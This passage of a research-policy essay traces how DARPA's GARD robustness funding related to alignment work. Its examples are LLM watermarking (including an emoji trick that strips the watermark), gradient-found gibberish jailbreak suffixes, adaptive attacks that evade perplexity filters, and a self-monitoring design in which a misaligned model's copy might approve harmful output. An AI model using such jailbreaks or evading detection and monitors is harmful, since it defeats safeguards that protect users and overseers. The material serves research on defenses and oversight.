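Interpretability research grew quickly in the same years, which counts against the displacement hypothesis. If security research had been drawing from a fixed supply of safety researchers, the other areas should have slowed. But governments can influence what researchers study. The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability, and Toner and Acharya suggest that its 2016 privacy law, which some people read as giving a right to explanations, may have helped. GARD could have had a similar effect on robustness research after 2019 that was too small or too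 late to show in these counts.

The counts are also imprecise. Toner and Acharya estimated that between 79% and 96% of the papers in each robustness group were relevant, and some alignment work is probably in groups they left out. Nor can the counts show what alignment papers researchers would have written without security funding.

### GARD money and a watermark for chatbots

Text was only an optional part of GARD, but by January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, some GARD money was supporting language model research. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes a way to mark a model's text so that software can recognize it later. The acknowledgments list GARD along with eight other awards and sponsors, so it is unclear how much of the work DARPA paid for. Two co-authors, Goldstein and Jonathan Katz, belonged to the Maryland team that UMIACS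 announced for GARD.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The watermark changes how it chooses each one:

1. The software turns the previous token into a seed for a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model then chooses as usual.

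A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely before, the model now picks green about 88% of the time. If the red token "Obama" was 99% likely to follow "Barack", it is still about 93% likely. The watermark therefore has the most effect where several words are plausible.

To check a text, a detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If the text has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, it computes:

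$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With 200 tokens and γ at one half, a person who doesn't know the lists should use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. The detector flags a passage when z is above 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens and should happen by chance about three times in 100,000. Watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens. The detector caught 98.4% of them and flagged no human text in that experiment.

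Light editing doesn't remove the mark. In a stricter version that never uses red tokens, suppose an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens out of 1,000. Each change can turn that token and the next one red, which leaves 600 green and a z of 6.3, still well above 4. One stronger attack is to ask the model to write an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, which makes the detector rebuild the wrong lists.

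Kirchenbauer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, and researchers still use their watermarking method as a standard case. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) analyzes its detection rates. Its weaknesses are better known now. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests that use only a model's answers to determine whether it has such a watermark. According to *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), people can also fake a watermark so that human writing appears to come from a model, and outside developers often can't add one because companies hide the model's probabilities.

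The watermark is spillover from a security program, but it has little to do with alignment. It helps readers, schools and websites deal with people who misuse a working model. It wouldn't show whether the model had aims of its own. It also falls outside GARD's original purpose, since nobody is deceiving the model. However, the Maryland team had planned from the start to work on systems such as fake-news detectors.

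### From image defenses to jailbreaks

Two other papers from the same institutions come closer to alignment, but neither names GARD. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which Goldstein and several of his coauthors on the watermark paper also worked on, lists no funders. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges DARPA and cites an agreement number. That agreement was probably part of GARD, because the researchers worked at Georgia Tech and Intel, which shared a GARD contract mainly for work on object detectors. The two papers are better evidence of where researchers applied their skills than of what GARD funded.

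Jain and colleagues, whose group had GARD funding, tested old ideas for defending image models against a new attack on chatbots. Kolter, who had alignment funding for robustness, had helped build the attack. It uses gradients to find a string of 20 gibberish tokens that makes a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

Their simplest defense measures how improbable a prompt is under a language model by averaging −ln(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Ordinary text with probabilities around 0.1 scores 2.3, while gibberish with probabilities around 0.0001 scores 9.2. A version that checked ten tokens at a time caught every attack, but it also flagged about 9% of harmless prompts, which is too many for a public chatbot.

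An adaptive attacker can search for a string that both works and reads more naturally. The most effective version, which used ten tokens, succeeded on 52% of requests and passed the filter 32% of the time. About one attempt in six would do both if the two outcomes were independent. The researchers wrote that an attacker in image recognition would expect to satisfy both conditions easily.

Another defense used a second model to paraphrase each prompt before it reached the chatbot. For one chatbot, this cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack, but it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10%. Adversarial training, the most durable defense for images, worked poorly. Computing a single attack could take hours, so the team trained only on harmful requests written by people, and 95% of attacks still succeeded against the resulting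 model.

Jain and colleagues suggested limiting attackers by how much computing they can use, since a chatbot's user has no reason to keep changes small. DARPA had also wanted GARD's guarantees to depend on the attacker's resources. Jain and colleagues also warned that better search methods could make language models as hard to defend as image classifiers. The results of Nasr and colleagues and of *Claudini* indicate that this has largely happened. *MemPoison* (2026) still uses the filter and paraphrasing as standard comparisons, but its attack on the memory of AI agents produces text natural enough to weaken the filter.

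Phute and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and gave the model's answer to another copy of the model, asking whether the answer was harmful. On 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers per model, GPT-3.5 classified its own output correctly 99% of the time and Llama 2 did so 94.6% of the time. When the question came before the answer, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its harmless answers, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet, compared with 9% when the question came after.

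The tests didn't fully support the claim that this approach cut attack success to "virtually 0", because the team couldn't get the gradient attack to work and didn't try to fool the checker. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports a more thorough evaluation in which the approach performed well, though the checker can also be attacked.

This is the closest of the three to alignment research, where people also use one model to monitor another. But it relies on the security framing, in which an attacker's prompt has misled the first copy. The second copy hasn't seen the prompt, so it can judge the answer fairly. If the model itself has the wrong aims, a second copy may share them and approve the answer, so alignment researchers can borrow the design but need a different reason to trust the monitor.

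### One government program for both

Before 2025, people who wanted public money for AI security seldom presented alignment as a rival. In July 2022, CSET and Stanford held a workshop on AI security with participants from companies, universities and government. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), recommended that public research efforts put more emphasis on AI security and pay for open-source tools. It also urged AI security researchers to work with cybersecurity specialists and people who study bias. Its summary of recommendations doesn't mention alignment, which is more consistent with the two fields having little contact than with security funding displacing alignment research.

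Alignment researchers sometimes benefited because robustness had become a respectable topic. In a forum post about *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks explained that the paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. Work on attacks was already well known in machine learning, while research on making AI honest was known mainly among people concerned with safety. A paper that covered both could introduce honesty research to readers interested in attacks.

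In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed combining alignment and security research in a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (quoted in DARPA, 2026). Alignment researchers use "AI control" for methods that limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developers. The program became AI Forge, a joint effort by DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

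Eight leading AI companies attended an AI Forge workshop in January 2026, and DARPA and its partners drew on it to write a list of research challenges. NSF defines the control part of the program broadly. Researchers are to produce evidence that today's models behave reliably, and also to lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". For the robustness part, researchers are still to assume "deliberate attack from a thinking adversary", much as in GARD.

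*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which invites universities to take part, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. It describes the aim of control as "ensuring reliable performance", which is narrower than NSF's wording and could describe almost any engineering project. If a university proposes work on hidden aims, reviewers might therefore expect something closer to product testing.

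Funding has lagged behind the announcements. In late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. Awards may have followed in the autumn. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grants website, puts each project at $750,000 to $3 million. If that is right, AI Forge would need about 28 to 113 projects to match GARD's total of roughly $85 million.

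The Action Plan is strong evidence against displacement in policy, since officials who saw security as a substitute for alignment would have had no reason to ask for control and interpretability too. But it also makes competition for funding possible. By August, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a fourth area, AI assurance, and all four will presumably draw on the same funds. Robustness has an advantage because it has established research groups, standard attacks and scores that a program manager can put in a contract. If most of the early awards go to robustness while good proposals on control go unfunded, that would be the first direct evidence of displacement.
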